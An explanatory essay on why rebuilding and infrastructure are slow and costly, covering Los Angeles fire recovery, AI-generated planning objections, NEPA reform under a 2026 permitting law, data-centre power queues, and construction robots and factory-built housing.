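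Few homes are finished partly because houses take a long time to build. In January 2026 the county had four finished homes and 440 under construction, according to Commercial Observer's *A Year After L.A. Fires, Rebuilding Is Arduous, Costly and Uneven* (2026), so the pace has picked up a great deal since. In Pacific Palisades, most of which lies in the City of Los Angeles, the city issued 1,055 permits for new buildings in the first ten months of 2026, and families could legally move into 76 of them, according to Crosstown's *To build or not to build in the Pacific Palisades* (2026). But construction time can't be the whole explanation, because after 15 months Los Angeles was rebuilding more slowly than places hit by other recent California wildfires, according to Dillon and McMinn's *California leaders promised fire recovery in record time. LA isn’t seeing it* (2026).

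Survivors report that money is their largest obstacle. In a July 2026 survey by the Department of Angels, a recovery group, homeowners estimated that they were an average of $500,000 short of the cost of rebuilding after insurance (LAist, 2026). Free design work worth $25,000 would close a twentieth of that gap. In the group's survey three months earlier, 26% of those whose homes were damaged or destroyed said they would rebuild or repair only if they could find a way to afford it, according to California Community Foundation's *Housing Support Running Out for LA Fire Survivors as Rebuilding Costs Soar*. UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute's *What Rebuilding Altadena Really Looks Like* (2026) reports a smaller average gap of $309,400 for a small group of Altadena households with recorded costs. A local builder told LAist that some owners have obtained a permit and then given up because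 of the cost.

The scale of the rebuilding has raised costs. Before the fires, builders in Pacific Palisades took out about 50 permits for new construction a year. An insurance broker told Crosstown that replacing a single burned house on an ordinary street there would cost $400 to $500 per square foot. A property economist who lost a home in the fire put the current cost at $1,200 to $1,500. The two may have had different houses in mind, but the broker also blames a shortage of contractors and workers for higher costs, and has heard of contractors asking for $50,000 to move a customer up the list. Farberov, writing for Realtor.com, links the labour shortage partly to immigration raids. Faster permits can make such a shortage worse because more owners then compete for the same crews at once.

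Approval has also remained slow or contentious for projects that depart from the simplest rules. In August 2026, one Palisades family was ready to rebuild but was still arguing with the city over a five-foot setback, the required gap between a building and the edge of its plot (Seedorff, 2026, *Palisades Fire family says City of LA is delaying rebuild over*). In Altadena, residents are backing a state bill to limit density, while developers are suing the county, alleging that it blocked them from using state laws that allow more homes on a plot (Chang, 2026, *What will a rebuilt Altadena look like?*). The emergency measures mostly made it faster to replace what had burned, and did much less to settle whether anyone could build more.

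### Objections for £45

In England, residents can comment on most planning applications, and councils have wide discretion over whether to approve them. Objector, a website launched at the end of 2025, analyses an application and ranks possible grounds for opposing it. For £45 it then produces letters, reports, videos and speeches, according to Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*. Its makers say they limit errors by having two AI systems check each other's work.

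Some residents use general chatbots instead. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a housing proposal in the Midlands that drew more than 500 emails from one person, all apparently written with AI. They included a 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement, and the critique was full of errors and made-up material. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) cites a developer who says a single scheme can now attract thousands of long objections based on similar templates.

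AI can also invent legal precedents. By June 2026 the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded more than 66 confirmed or suspected cases of made-up citations in British courts and tribunals. The two that Duck describes concern housing law, not planning applications. In a planning appeal in Wiltshire, an inspector suspected that an objector had used AI because of the submission's length, unusual layout and large number of cited cases. The evidence from planning still consists of individual cases, and it doesn't show how much longer decisions now take.

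These tools also have a reasonable defence. Developers have long paid consultants to write their planning documents, and now also use AI to draft them, while most residents could not afford consultants. A resident may know that a lane floods every winter but not which policy makes that relevant, and AI can identify the policy.

One objector accidentally sent the council a whole conversation with ChatGPT, which shows how AI can make objections both more useful and longer. ChatGPT first helped connect the resident's own concerns with planning policy, which gave the council local knowledge in a more useful form. When the resident asked whether there was anything else to add, ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage and community identity, which the resident had not mentioned. These suggestions gave the council more to read without showing that anyone locally was worried about them.

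### Tools for reading the responses

Councils can use AI to handle the extra text. Planners in Cambridge and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI, a tool that sorts comments by subject and summarises them. In a trial described in MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), it summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. The consultations were about general planning guidance, so the trial didn't test the tool on objections to a particular building. Five more authorities have since been testing it, with planning officers checking its summaries.

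If an officer spends five minutes on each letter, 1,000 letters take about 83 hours. PlanAI would do the same work in a little over an hour. But summarising only deals with repetition. Officials still have to read and record what people send. If the letters raise ten new issues, someone has to decide whether each is valid, and the developer may have to pay for another flood or traffic study.

The British government announced in 2026 that English councils would try out a tool Google built to help process applications. In August, Duck wrote that it was not yet clear whether the tool would solve the problem of mass objections.

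### Where an objection can change the decision

Under by-right approval, an objection matters only if it shows that the design breaks a written rule, so the number of objections makes no difference. Plan-review software can help the developer find any breach before opponents do. AI should therefore speed up by-right approvals, provided the rules are clear enough for software to apply. Opponents would have more to gain from changing the rules than from objecting to individual projects, and some Altadena residents are trying to do this.

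Objections have more influence when review is discretionary. English planning officers are supposed to give an argument the same weight however many people make it, but Duck warns that large numbers of objections can sway the elected councillors who often make the final decision. AI can also help opponents find new arguments or prepare appeals that once required a lawyer.

More appeals could cancel the time that software saves. About one in five environmental reviews in Los Angeles leads to an appeal. If each appeal added 180 days, a figure chosen only for illustration, appeals would add an average of 36 days per review. If AI doubled the share of reviews appealed, the average would rise by another 36 days, almost as much as the 40 days that Seattle expects the pilot's checks to save.

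AI is therefore likely to help small, routine projects more than large, contested ones. This could give Los Angeles developers another reason to stay below the 50-home threshold for discretionary review. If D'Amico and colleagues are right that small projects have held back construction productivity, AI could shorten the average permit wait while discouraging the large projects that would do most to lower building costs.

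Governments can limit the damage without giving up discretion. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, asks people to declare their use of AI and take responsibility for the accuracy of what they submit. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* suggests extending this to all applications and adding word limits and firm deadlines. For the longer term, it proposes polling a representative sample of residents. Councillors would learn more about local opinion from a poll than from letters, and there would be no advantage in sending hundreds of them.

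By-right approval also has a drawback, because strict rules can't allow for unusual cases. If Seattle's staff had been unable to waive the survey for the basement project, the owner would have had to pay for a study of a slope the work didn't touch.

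## Why do railways, roads and power lines cost so much, and what could AI change?

A railway or power line crosses many owners' land, so a government usually has to approve the route, whereas a city can let people build ordinary houses by right. Governments also pay for most roads and railways. The cost therefore depends heavily on what they choose to build, how they buy it and how easily others can stop it. AI could help with parts of this.

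### The interstate highways

The interstate highways provide a long record of American infrastructure costs because states built them over several decades to broadly similar federal standards. In *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow find that real spending per new mile more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s.

Most of the increase remains after Brooks and Liscow allow for slope, population density and water along the route, so it is probably not mainly due to states building the easy stretches before the mountains and cities. The prices of construction labour and materials also explain little of it. This counts against Baumol's cost disease, which would work mainly through builders' wages.

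Crews could also have become slower, which wouldn't show up in input prices. Judging by Goolsbee and Syverson's figures, this effect is probably too small to explain a tripling. Even if productivity had already fallen by the full 40% they report for 1970 to 2020, the same work would have needed only about 67% more labour.

Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for about half of the increase. Richer people may want, and be willing to pay for, quieter roads that do less damage to their neighbourhoods. Brooks and Liscow suggest that from about 1970 these people also gained the legal means to demand such roads, which the paper calls "citizen voice". The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect in 1970. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled for residents fighting a highway through a Memphis park, which encouraged courts to review government decisions of this kind more closely.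 Costs began to climb at about the same time, and the link between income and spending per mile grew stronger.

Interstate 696 in the Detroit suburbs shows how giving citizens a say can make a road more expensive but also better for some of the people who live near it. Its last section, opened in 1989, runs under three landscaped plazas, built partly so that Orthodox Jewish residents could still walk to synagogue.

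Brooks and Liscow call their evidence suggestive, and much else changed around 1970. If they are right, AI could lower costs in one way and raise them in another. People at a public meeting could use it to find out within minutes what a noise wall or a different route would cost, which might discourage the most expensive requests. But if AI also made people much richer, they would probably ask for more walls and tunnels.

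### Why New York pays so much for a subway

The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, has collected the costs of hundreds of urban railways and studied a few cities in detail. Its 2023 final report found that the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost 8 to 12 times as much as a comparable line in a group of cheaper European and Turkish cases. The report attributes the difference to several causes, and AI would help with some much more than others.

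New York's stations are far larger than their trains require. In the cheaper cities, the hole dug for a station is only slightly longer than the platform, while on Second Avenue it was about twice as long as the platform. Separate rooms for different departments of the transit agency took up part of the extra space. AI could produce a compact layout and show what each extra room costs, but a manager would still have to tell the departments to share rooms.

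Simpler stations helped Boston cut the cost of its Green Line Extension. In 2015 the estimated cost reached about $3 billion, and the state nearly cancelled the project. The transit agency replaced elaborate station buildings with open platforms, strengthened its management team and finished the line in 2022 for about $2.3 billion, almost a quarter less than that estimate.

Staffing is another large cause of high costs. Labour makes up 40% to 60% of construction costs in New York, compared with 19% to 30% in Turkey, Italy and Sweden, although Swedish wages are high. If New York's share is 50% and the city cut its crews until labour made up 25%, with other spending unchanged, the total would fall by a third. Better drawings would do little to shrink crews, because union agreements and custom set the size of many of them. AI could help an agency show how many people a task needs, but the agency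 would still have to negotiate the change.

AI looks most useful for agencies that lack expertise. Many American transit agencies employ so few engineers that they sometimes pay consultants to supervise other consultants. Design and management took about a fifth of the Second Avenue budget, roughly double or more the usual share in cheaper countries. With AI, a small team could check a consultant's quantities, compare a design with hundreds of foreign stations and question an unnecessary tunnel, though it would still need someone senior enough to act on what it found.

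Cheaper design alone would bring modest savings. If AI did all the design and management work for free, the cost of New York's tunnels would fall by about 21%. By Potter's figures, Berlin builds similar tunnels for 13% of New York's cost per mile, so New York would still pay about six times as much as Berlin.

American procurement also raises bids. Agencies often have to take the lowest bid, then argue with the contractor over every change. Contractors expect these disputes and charge more because of them. Italian agencies use published lists of itemised prices, which makes it easier to agree what a change should cost. AI could build such a list from old contracts and flag prices that look too high. It couldn't change the law on choosing a bidder or persuade more companies to compete.

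### Would better estimates lower the cost?

Accurate estimates would help governments choose projects, but wouldn't make those projects cheaper to build. They may also be hard to get for reasons other than a lack of forecasting skill. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecasts with final costs for 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost an average of 45% more than forecast and roads 20% more, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

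Nearly nine projects in ten cost more than expected. If these were honest mistakes, overestimates should have been about as common as underestimates, and forecasters should have learned from their errors. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that promoters often understate costs to get projects approved. A promoter could ignore an AI estimate or feed the model favourable assumptions, so the estimate would do more good if an independent body produced it and published it before the vote.

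### How environmental review works

NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they approve or fund them. Small, routine actions can qualify for a categorical exclusion, which exempts them from detailed study. Others need a short environmental assessment, and those likely to have significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. For an impact statement, the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers them in a final version and then makes its decision.

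The act governs the review procedure, so an agency may approve a harmful project if it has studied the harm properly. A court asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily, not whether the judge would have made the same choice, as Waters (2026) explains in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*. The Supreme Court strengthened this rule in May 2025 in *Seven County*, a case about an oil railway, when it told courts to defer substantially to agencies on how much a review should cover.

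Even so, the reviews are long. They often run to nearly 600 pages and take almost five years, according to a study cited in AM 590 The Answer's *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews*. One reason is that an agency can't know in advance which omission a court will object to. If S is the time it spends on the review, p is the chance that a court cancels the approval and L is the delay that would follow, the expected wait is

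W = S + p × L

The threat of lawsuits can slow even projects that never go to court. Suppose a review takes 24 months, with a 30% chance that a lawsuit then delays the project by four years. The expected wait is 38.4 months. If six more months of study would halve the risk, the expected wait would fall to 37.2 months, so the agency has good reason to do the extra work. But every project would then spend six more months in review, including those that nobody would have sued over.

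Large energy projects often face lawsuits. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) cites a study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, of projects that completed full impact statements. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. Those projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for the others. This difference may overstate the delay caused by lawsuits, since projects that attract them are probably harder to build for other reasons.

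The Breakthrough Institute, another research group, reviewed 387 NEPA cases decided by federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years. That average is probably higher than it would be for all NEPA lawsuits, because the review covers only cases that were appealed.

Delay is expensive if the money has already been spent on the project. Joule Post estimates that a 500-megawatt solar plant costs about $845 million. At a 10% annual return, leaving all that money idle for 15 months would cost about $106 million, or an eighth of the plant's price. The real cost is usually lower, because a cautious developer won't buy the panels until any lawsuit is over.

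AI could speed up the writing by assembling maps and earlier studies and by sorting and answering comments. Fieldwork is harder to speed up because, for example, a survey of nesting eagles has to wait for the nesting season.

### The law of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, known as BAAJA. The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. The table shows the changes that most affect how long a project takes.

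| Rule | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| If a court finds the review flawed | It could cancel the approval or halt work | It returns the review to the agency, and the approval stands |
| Who may sue | People harmed by the decision | Those who raised the issue in public comments and allege direct harm |
| Halting work during the case | Possible | Not for a NEPA violation alone |
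| Federal power to approve interstate power lines | Only in designated corridors | Outside those corridors too |

The old default time limit was six years. NEPA set no deadline of its own, so suits fell under Section 2401(a) of Title 28 of the US Code, which requires a civil complaint against the United States "within six years after the right of action first accrues". Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) gives the old limit as five years, and Joule Post gives it as up to six. A separate statute already gave opponents of many highway and public transport projects only 150 days, so the new deadline changes little for roads and subways.

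For energy projects too, the limit on what courts can order may matter much more than the deadline. David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, accepts in his memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that 150 days is plenty for anyone who followed the review, and that opponents usually sue quickly anyway. The limit on courts would reduce L in the formula above, the project's delay after a loss in court, to almost nothing. An agency would then have no reason to spend six more months making its review harder to attack.

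The law also bars agencies, with some exceptions, from revoking or materially changing a permit that was in effect on or after 6 November 2026. Developers of all kinds want this protection because the Trump administration has blocked wind farms.

For power lines, the law makes regional planning compulsory and gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) more authority, according to Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026). A line between two windy states and a distant city may bring little benefit to a state in the middle, so that state has reason to refuse it. FERC will now have more power to approve such a line even if that state objects. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, told DiGangi (2026), in *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*, that the rules on sharing the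 cost of lines were probably the most important part of the bill.

### The arguments for and against it

The law's supporters include labour unions, oil and gas companies and much of the renewable energy industry. Jason Grumet, who heads the American Clean Power Association, expects permitting for major projects to take two or three years instead of six to eight, Inquisitr reports. White House economists estimate that the law could add up to half a percentage point to annual economic growth. Grumet speaks for companies that will benefit, and the growth figure is an upper estimate from the administration that signed the law.

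Opponents include environmental groups, many tribes and most Democrats in Congress. Their main objection is that the same change in incentives that should speed up reviews could also make them worse, because an agency has little reason to write a good review if a bad one can't stop a project. Bookbinder's later memo, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), gives the hypothetical example of a two-page statement that finds no significant harm from a coal-fired power station in a poor neighbourhood. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that without real remedies the act will be almost impossible to enforce, especially against an administration acting in bad faith.

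The law firm Arnold & Porter disputes this in an analysis paid for by C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that backed the bill and sent the analysis to Congress. The firm argues that agencies will still need careful environmental analysis to defend their permits under other laws. It also reads the ban on changing permits more narrowly than the bill's opponents do, because the ban exempts court orders and actions taken under other applicable laws.

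Both sides may be exaggerating how much will change in court. Bookbinder writes that the new limit on remedies changes less than one might think, because judges were already reluctant to cancel permits, especially after *Seven County*, but also writes in the same memo that the bill "effectively repeals" NEPA. Both can be true only if agencies' fear of losing in court mattered more than their actual losses. If so, the bill could shorten reviews considerably, but also make them much worse.

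The new rule that people can sue only over issues they raised themselves could unintentionally encourage opponents to raise every possible issue during the comment period, and AI makes long objections easy to write. Agencies could then have more to read just as their deadlines get shorter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress also needs to pay for more agency staff if it wants permitting done well. McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, thinks FERC's main question is how to prioritise its new workload.

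AI could do some of this work. The law sets data and technology standards for software that agencies use in reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which summarises the bill as introduced. Shared data would make it easier for software to reuse earlier studies, such as one of the same river. But reusing a study is safe only if it is relevant to the new project. In September 2026 an appeals board in the Interior Department halted the first data centre approved on federal land, because officials had relied on a review written for a solar plant (Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*).

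### What the law leaves to states and cities

NEPA applies only when a federal agency approves or pays for a project, so it doesn't cover most new housing. National associations of counties and cities supported the permitting reform bill, partly because federal reviews can delay local projects (Kushner, 2026, *Permitting reform bill benefits local housing, infrastructure projects, county group says*). But the bill doesn't change zoning, building codes or state environmental laws such as California's.

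The law also does little about the causes of high subway costs. New York can still build stations twice as long as their platforms, with the same crews and contracts. The law does reduce states' influence over energy projects somewhat, by making it harder for them to refuse a water quality certificate and by widening FERC's authority over power lines.

Even for power lines, federal review is only one obstacle. The Niskanen Center's *Evidence based recommendations for overcoming barriers to federal transmission permitting* finds that only 3.5% of transmission projects in the 2010s went through the most rigorous federal review. Most of these were long lines, so they made up 26% of the new miles. The law could therefore greatly affect the lines that link regions but have almost no effect on the many short ones.

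### Data centres as a test

Data centres show which delays remain when a builder has plenty of money. Their owners can outbid almost anyone for labour and equipment, and they earn more by opening sooner. Some of these owners also make the best AI.

AI companies can put up data centres quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned a former factory in Memphis into a working data centre in 122 days, by its own account. The local grid couldn't supply enough power that soon, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center had counted 35 of them. The turbines let xAI avoid waiting for a grid connection, but their power was dirtier, and the company was by then in a legal dispute over air pollution permits.

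Few cities could power all of their planned data centres this way. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (2026), as reported by Asianet Newsable, projects that data centres worldwide will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double their current use. It lists slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the main limits on growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have proposed far more data centres than the grid can now support, and the agency expects that some will never be built.

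New power plants face a similar queue. At the end of 2024, about 2,290 gigawatts of plants and batteries were waiting to connect to American grids, nearly twice the capacity of all existing plants, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in Joule Post. The median project completed between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from requesting a connection to starting operation. In the mid-Atlantic region, which includes Northern Virginia, some projects waited more than eight years.

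AI could shorten part of this wait. Before a plant connects, engineers simulate its effect on the surrounding network and work out which lines and substations need upgrading. If one plant drops out, they may have to repeat the calculations for the plants behind it in the queue. In 2025 the mid-Atlantic grid operator, PJM, began working with Google on AI tools to process applications faster. Faster studies would also make it easier to test whether a small change, such as running a data centre at lower power on the hottest afternoons, could avoid an upgrade.

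If the study finds that the grid does need a new transformer, the project has to wait for one to be made. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that a large power transformer took about 128 weeks to arrive, roughly two and a half years. A rich buyer can pay to move up the queue, but this pushes another buyer back until manufacturers add capacity. The new law requires data centres to have plans to pay for the extra generation and transmission they need, or to build their own power sources. This protects other customers from higher bills, but it doesn't shorten the wait for equipment.

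Local consent can be even harder to get. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large proposal. Counties and townships in Georgia, Indiana and Michigan have also passed temporary bans. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, local opponents helped to block $18 billion of American data centre projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. These figures may exaggerate the effect of opposition, since some projects had other problems and some developers moved to another town.

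Developers can relocate a planned data centre much more easily than most infrastructure. A company refused permission in one county can look for land and power in the next, but a subway has to run under the city it serves, and a power line has to cross every county between the wind farm and its customers.

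## Can robots and factories replace construction workers?

Site labour makes up about 32% of the price of a new American home, so machines that do physical work could save far more than AI that only does paperwork. So far, these machines do only a small part of construction work.

### Why builders want machines

The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade body, and NCCER, a training organisation, survey construction firms every year. Their *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) finds that 87% of firms have openings for craft workers, who do the physical work. Electricians are the hardest to find, and 81% of the firms looking for them report difficulty. Worker shortages have delayed projects at 42% of firms, more than any other cause.

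Immigration enforcement has made labour shortages worse for some builders. About 29% of firms reported some effect over the previous six months. Subcontractors lost workers at 16% of firms, and workers left or stayed away because of actual or rumoured enforcement at 12%. Data centres also compete for workers, so the AI boom is probably making other buildings more expensive for now. Among firms that reported on the effects of data centre projects, 58% said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers, and 49% said they had put pressure on wages.

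The survey doesn't show a general lack of people willing to work. In the past year 37% of firms cut their workforce by at least 5%, while 34% expanded theirs by at least that much. Half of firms say applicants lack the necessary skills or licences. AGC also campaigns for more training money and legal routes for foreign workers. Its members mostly build offices, factories and roads, so the survey is weaker evidence about housebuilding.

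Contractors expect AI to help mainly in the office. Within their own firms, 67% expect a large effect on estimating and bidding, 66% on reviewing documents and contracts, and 62% on scheduling. Estimators are hard to hire too, but faster estimates don't reduce the labour needed for on-site work such as wiring a house.

### The work in a house, trade by trade

The table splits site labour across the stages of construction in proportion to what builders told NAHB they spend on each. It assumes labour is half the cost of every stage, which is probably too low for painting and too high for windows.

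| Stage | Share of site labour | What machines can do | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 11% | Guide diggers by satellite; tie steel bars on flat bridge decks | Hidden rock and pipes, wet or sloping ground |
| Frame | 17% | Cut and nail wall panels and roof trusses in factories | Fitting straight parts to a foundation that is slightly out of line |
| Roofing, cladding and windows | 13% | Lay roof shingles, in prototypes | Edges, openings, wind and height |
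| Plumbing, wiring and heating | 19% | Drill ceiling holes in large buildings | Threading pipes and cables through tight spaces |
| Interior finishes | 24% | Spray and sand drywall; paint | Cutting tiles, trim and cabinets to fit |
| Site work, final steps and other | 16% | Mark out floors; move earth | Many short, different jobs |

Building systems and interior finishes account for about 43% of the labour, and machines do very little of either in ordinary houses. One difficulty is that the work consists of long chains of small operations. If a job has n operations and a robot gets each one right with probability p, it finishes without a mistake with probability

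pⁿ

If fitting a bathroom took 200 operations, a robot with a 99% chance of success at each would complete 13% of bathrooms without a mistake, and one with a 99.9% chance would complete 82%. Someone would have to stay nearby in either case, unless the robot could notice and correct its own errors. Mistakes in plumbing and wiring are expensive to find later, so an inspector usually has to see the work before another crew covers it with drywall.

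Small jobs are a further problem for specialised machines. Suppose a robot works four times as fast as a person but needs two hours to unload, position and calibrate. It would finish a 40-hour job in 12 hours, but a one-hour job would take it two and a quarter hours. It would save time only on jobs that take a person more than about two hours and 40 minutes. Building a house involves many shorter jobs, and so does repair work.

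Seeing, moving and handling objects are easy for people but hard for machines, while the reverse is often true of mathematics. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. In a numerical example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation to automate as an hour of mental work. If the world's computing capacity grows by about 22% a year, machines can do all the mental work in the example after 12 years and all the physical work after 92.

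The 80-year gap depends heavily on rough guesses. If computing capacity doubled every year, the wait to automate physical work would fall from 92 years to about 27. Some robot control models already run on a single graphics card, which suggests that the figure for physical work is too high. A lack of training data and of durable, sensitive hands may limit robots more than a lack of computing power. The example is more useful for explaining why office work is changing first than for predicting when building work will change.

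### Robots on site

Layout robots are among the construction robots closest to routine use. They drive across a bare concrete floor and print the positions of walls and pipes on it, a job that crews usually do with tape measures and chalk. HP has claimed its machine is up to ten times as fast as a crew. That speed helps in a hospital, which needs thousands of marks, but a house takes so little time to lay out that the saving would be tiny.

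Drywall robots take over more of the work. Canvas, a Californian company, developed a machine that sprays filler over the joints between boards and sands it smooth. The company said the machine cut this job from about a week to two days. People still hang the boards and finish the corners the machine can't reach. Like most layout robots, it suits long walls in large buildings.

A fast machine may not sell if it still needs several people to run it. The makers of SAM, an American bricklaying robot from the 2010s, said it could lay about 3,000 bricks a day, against a mason's 500 or so. But it needed an operator, someone to load it, and a mason to tidy the mortar and lay the awkward bricks. Contractors bought few. If three people tend a machine that does the work of six, it halves the labour at best, and the contractor also has to pay for the machine.

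Earthmoving is more promising to automate because excavators already exist and the task is repetitive. Mining companies have run driverless trucks since the late 2000s, on private roads with few people around. Construction sites are less orderly, but in a supervised trial in 2025, self-driving excavators from the start-up Bedrock Robotics loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth at the site of a new factory. The volume moved doesn't show whether this cost less than using human operators.

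Builders now use 3D printing for whole neighbourhoods as well as single demonstration houses. *Robots build one of world's largest printed neighbourhoods* (Quirke, 2026) describes a development of 106 homes in Salida, Colorado. In 2024 Reuters reported that at an earlier project of about 100 homes near Austin, Texas, printing the walls of a house took about three weeks, and the homes sold for roughly $450,000 to $600,000. The printer makes only the walls, and crews there installed the foundations and roofs in the usual way, so most of the labour in the table is still needed.

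A single design of humanoid robot could in theory do all of these jobs. But manufacturers plan to start in easier places than building sites, such as car factories, which have level floors, good light and the same parts every day. In January 2026 Hyundai said that Atlas, the humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, would sort parts in a car factory from 2028 and assemble them from 2030.

Almost all of these speeds come from companies that sell the machines. Each is also for a single task, so they are of little use in estimating the cost of a finished building.

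### AI in the site office

The largest recent estimate of what AI could save comes from a September 2026 paper by the contractor Suffolk Construction and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They calculate that AI could cut project costs by 17% to 20% and schedules by 22% to 25%. The paper covers design automation, off-site manufacturing, permitting, scheduling, skilled labour and subcontracting, and supply chains and procurement (Quirke, 2026, *The six construction domains ripest for AI improvement*).

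Thibault (2026), in *Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction*, reports that the savings come from all six areas combined. On the $500,000 home, cutting construction costs by 17% to 20% would save about $55,000 to $64,000, or 11% to 13% of the price. Two of the areas, factories and permits, mostly fall outside the running of a site office, so office software alone would save less. These figures are calculations of what AI could save, not results from finished buildings, and Suffolk has an interest in the idea because it markets itself to clients partly on its use of AI.

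The savings are plausible in principle. Software can detect that a duct runs through a beam while the building is still a drawing, when moving the duct costs almost nothing. Moving it on site may stop several crews. Software that tracks deliveries can also warn a manager that the windows will be late, so the plasterers don't arrive at a building open to the rain.

Builders have begun to use AI, though mostly in trials. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026), in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, polled surveyors and other professionals worldwide. Of the construction respondents, 39% said their organisation was running early pilots, 19% said it used AI regularly in some processes, up from 12% a year earlier, and about 4% said it used AI widely.

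Commercial property firms were just as likely to be running pilots, but 29% had reached regular use. Storey and colleagues suggest this is because a property company keeps the same buildings and records for years, while a builder starts each project with new data from a different set of firms and has to recover the tool's cost on that one job. When asked how much AI would raise productivity over the next year, British construction respondents most often answered "not sure".

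A survey by the consultancy BRG, *Construction Firms Are Investing Millions in AI* (2026), finds that AI has not reduced headcount so far and that the return on the investment is unclear. Loria (2026), in *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs*, adds that construction lags other industries in setting rules for human oversight.

Kenny Ingram, an executive at the software company IFS, says in *‘Not being used to reduce labour’* (Quirke, 2026) that he has seen no real evidence of companies using AI to reduce labour. He describes a very large construction company that tried to automate procurement with AI agents, failed, and had to recruit procurement staff for its sites instead. Suffolk places "AI Engineers" in its project teams, which initially adds jobs. These engineers could still pay for themselves by preventing delays, so AI may save money even if headcount doesn't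 fall.

### Why factories have not taken over

A factory avoids many of the problems of a building site. The floor is level, the weather doesn't matter and the same machine can repeat an operation all day. Governments and investors have therefore tried many times to move housebuilding indoors.

In 1969 the American federal housing department launched Operation Breakthrough, which chose 22 industrial building systems and put up almost 3,000 homes on nine sites. The department hoped large orders would follow. But President Nixon froze federal housing subsidies in January 1973, and housing starts fell from about 2.4 million in 1972 to 1.2 million in 1975. Few of the systems survived, though the programme helped persuade many states to approve factory-built homes under a single statewide code.

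Katerra, a Californian start-up founded in 2015, raised about $2 billion from private investors instead of relying on public orders. It built factories and bought architecture and contracting firms to control everything from design to installation. It took on many kinds of building before its factories were working reliably, ran over budget and closed in 2021. Its failure is as much evidence against rapid expansion as against prefabrication, but it could spread the cost of such large factories only by expanding fast.

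The basic arithmetic is the same for any housing factory. If S is what the factory saves on each home before transport and fixed costs, t is the cost of haulage per mile, d is the distance, F is the plant's fixed cost per year and n is the number of homes it makes, the net saving on each home is

S − t × d − F / n

The table assumes that S is $25,000, hauling all the loads for one house costs $40 a mile, and the plant costs $10 million a year whether or not it is busy. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real factory.

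| Homes a year | Distance | Haulage per home | Fixed cost per home | Net saving per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 miles | $8,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 500 | 200 miles | $8,000 | $20,000 | −$3,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 miles | $20,000 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |

The factory loses money if orders halve, even if it replaces the lost orders with sales 500 miles away. Housing demand often falls by half or more. American housing starts fell by almost three quarters between 2005 and 2009. An ordinary builder can stop hiring subcontractors in a slump, but a factory owner still has to pay for the building and the machines.

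Local rules shrink the market further. Gyourko points out that some American jurisdictions require particular types of modular housing, and that a larger number ban it. A single standard would let companies spread development costs over many more homes. A design that costs $50 million to develop adds $50,000 to the cost of each home if the company sells 1,000 homes, but only $1,000 if it sells 50,000.

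Manufactured homes, formerly called mobile homes, show that a common standard helps only if buyers have somewhere to put the house. A national building code has covered these homes since 1976, and by the industry's figures they cost roughly half as much per square foot to build as ordinary houses, partly because they are simpler. Yet annual shipments fell from about 580,000 in 1973 to about 100,000 in 2024. The national code overrides local building codes but not zoning, and many towns restrict where people may put these homes. Difficulty with financing and a poor reputation also hurt sales.

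Factory-made buildings have a larger market in other countries. Dodge Construction Network reports that North America trails other regions in designing buildings for factory production. In Sweden, factories make the main parts of more than four fifths of detached houses. Long winters make indoor work attractive there, and most of the factories ship flat panels, which take up less room on a lorry than finished rooms. Factories haven't made building cheap in Sweden, where construction prices are among the highest in the European Union, but prices might be even higher without them.

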